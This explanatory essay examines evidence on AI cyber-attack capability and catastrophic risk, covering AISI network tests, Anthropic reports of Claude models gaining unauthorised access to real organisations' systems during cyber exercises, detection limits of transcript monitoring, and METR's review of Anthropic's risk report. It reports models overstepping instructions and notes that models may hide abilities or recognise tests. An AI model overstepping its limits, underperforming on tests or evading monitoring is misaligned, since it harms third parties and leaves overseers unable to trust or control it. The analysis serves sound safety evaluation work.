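Failures are harder to interpret than successes. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but AISI notes that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve a model's results. A failed test therefore shows only that the model did not succeed with the help it had. When a laboratory tests a door lock, successes are harder to interpret, because one stranger getting in is little evidence of the usual error rate.

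Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a comparable real network:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which would refuse many such requests in public use.
- No security staff or AI defenders responded to signs of an attack.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.
- AISI had turned off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates.

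The lack of defenders may matter most. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, long enough for an alert security team to cut it off if the attack set off any alarms. AISI did not test whether the models could avoid detection or find another way in if someone blocked the first. The router mistake affects the comparison between models less, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed.

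Other conditions made the test harder than many real attacks. The network had no employees to trick and no forgotten old equipment. Criminals could also guide the model, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help them. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations rely partly on cloud services, which could make an attack easier or harder. Nobody can calculate the combined effect of these differences, so the 100% success rate does not predict how often attacks on a real company would succeed.

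Testing a model without safeguards is realistic for some attackers, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's filters. In 2025, AISI found that such models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks. By July 2026 it measured a smaller gap, but warned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match the most recent jumps in performance.

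For some decisions, it is enough to show that a model has an ability. OpenAI puts a model in its "Critical" category if it can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack against hardened targets when given only a general goal. After preliminary pre-release tests of Astra, the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. Zero Energy tests almost exactly the ability in that definition, and both Astra models showed it on one network. The NCSC urged organisations to reassess their resilience, which is reasonable even without an estimate of how often attacks will succeed.

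### Why real attacks are not a test

An operational test would let the models attack organisations that had not agreed to it, and two groups of accidents in 2026 show why that is unacceptable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model also had internet access, and in nine of 43 runs it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

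AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the model had not escaped from a closed environment. Testers commonly do both when they want to measure a model's full ability. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests.

In the other group of accidents, nobody had intended to connect the models to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

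These accidents prove that models can get into some real systems, but they are poor substitutes for a field trial. Nobody chose the targets as a representative sample, and the models were supposed to be solving an exercise. The nine runs out of 43 therefore measure how often one model overstepped its instructions in one unusual setup, not how often a criminal using the same model would succeed.

A company could let a model attack the company's network, as many already pay human experts to do. This would add real staff, old equipment and active defenders to the test. But the companies that volunteered would probably be more confident in their security than average, and the testers would have to stop the model before it did any damage.

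Defence is easier to test in live use. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), a British government case study, describes weekly sessions in which officials and specialists used frontier models to search the government's public code for flaws. The two bodies set up the sessions because a high benchmark score does not necessarily mean a model will find and fix real vulnerabilities. They could test the models on real systems because the government owned the code and could fix any flaws they found.

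The number of flaws that AI finds is another tempting measure of the danger. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a company that tests the security risks of AI models, reports how often two OpenAI models met security goals on real software and hardware, including by finding previously unknown flaws:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
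| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | None | None |

Reporting each difficulty level separately has the same advantage as reporting each type of fake separately, because an average would hide that neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges. But the levels look unreliable, since Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Perhaps there were too few challenges at each level, or challenges that are hard for people are not always hard for models.

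A flaw that a model finds may never lead to an attack, because the software's maker may fix it before anyone else discovers it, or attackers may be unable to reach it. If developers use AI to search their own products, the number of known flaws will rise while the products become safer. Suppose the number of flaws recorded in a year rises from 40,000 to 80,000, and attackers are known to exploit 1% in both years. The number of exploited flaws has doubled from 400 to 800, but the number of successful attacks may have risen or fallen, because criminals can use one flaw against thousands of victims and another against a single one.

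Records of exploited flaws are closer to the outcome, but they contain only attacks that somebody noticed and traced to a particular flaw. They rarely show whether the attacker used AI, and they do not count failed attempts, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them. They also miss break-ins through a badly configured network, which may involve no software flaw.

### How much a clean record proves about rare harms

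Some harms are so serious that even a very low rate would matter, and a low rate is hard to establish. Suppose a developer examines 1.3 million independent conversations, the total in OpenAI's replay study, and finds no case of a particular catastrophic harm. By the rule of 3, the true rate could still be as high as:

3 / 1,300,000 = 2.3 per million, or about 2,300 per billion

To show that the rate is below one per billion, the developer would need three billion conversations with no cases. OpenAI's total also covered four model releases. If each had supplied a quarter of the conversations, there would be 325,000 per model, and finding no cases in them could not rule out a rate as high as about 9,200 per billion.

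The calculation assumes that the developer would have noticed every case. If monitoring detects only a share d of them, and N is the number of conversations, the limit becomes:

highest plausible rate = 3 / (N × d)

With d = 0.5 the limit doubles to about 4,600 per billion, and with d = 0.1 it rises to about 23,000. The developer usually does not know d, and so does not know the real limit either.

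Anthropic initially missed one incident like those in its cyber tests because its search left out the transcripts containing it. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. In August, while collecting material to share with METR, it found another set of transcripts in which Claude also turned out to have had internet access. This set contained a fourth incident, from January, which better detection within the first 141,000 transcripts would not have found.

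Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four is some evidence that the method works, but it is compatible with a detection rate as low as 47%. The true rate could be even lower if the company designed the search with those incidents in mind. Anthropic could measure the rate better by adding invented incidents of several kinds to the transcripts, much as the British police sent their own staff past the cameras.

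The limit also holds only if future conversations resemble the recorded ones. This assumption is weakest for deliberate harm, because a million ordinary conversations may contain none from the few people who would use a model for an attack. Those people can also try many times and wait for a better model. A developer has to test the model's abilities and safeguards directly to learn what they could do.

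### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers cannot count catastrophes that have not happened, so they argue from indirect evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models was low as of July. The previous report, in February, had called the risk very low. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across many situations would probably have shown up in its tests, and that its safeguards would probably stop much of the harm from the remaining misalignment.

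Each part of the argument can make up for weaknesses in the others, but only if they do not fail together. In the report's limitations, Anthropic says that its models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes and may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model with both traits could score low on tests of dangerous abilities and behave well on tests of its intentions, which would undermine two parts of the argument. Separate results for each part do not show how often the parts fail together, as with the three steps of an identity check by phone.

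In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the safeguards and to alignment training, which is meant to make a model inclined to behave well.

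This reason will weaken as models improve. In AISI's network test, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and the Astra models always did, which shows how fast that can happen. Those are OpenAI's models and the test covered only one kind of ability, but an argument based on limited abilities needs rechecking with each new model. METR reached a similar view of another part of Anthropic's report the following month. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

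Jurkovic and colleagues criticized the evidence much more than the conclusion. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Suppose a reader thought, before seeing the report, that there was a 10% chance the risk was high. If the methods would detect a high risk 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm, a reassuring report lowers that chance to about 2%. If they would detect it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 8%.

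Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not check the claims against the company's raw data. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. For the November review, METR had extensive private data and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything.

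Even the internal report changed METR's view of the safeguards. It contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public version would therefore probably overestimate how much misbehaviour Anthropic would notice.
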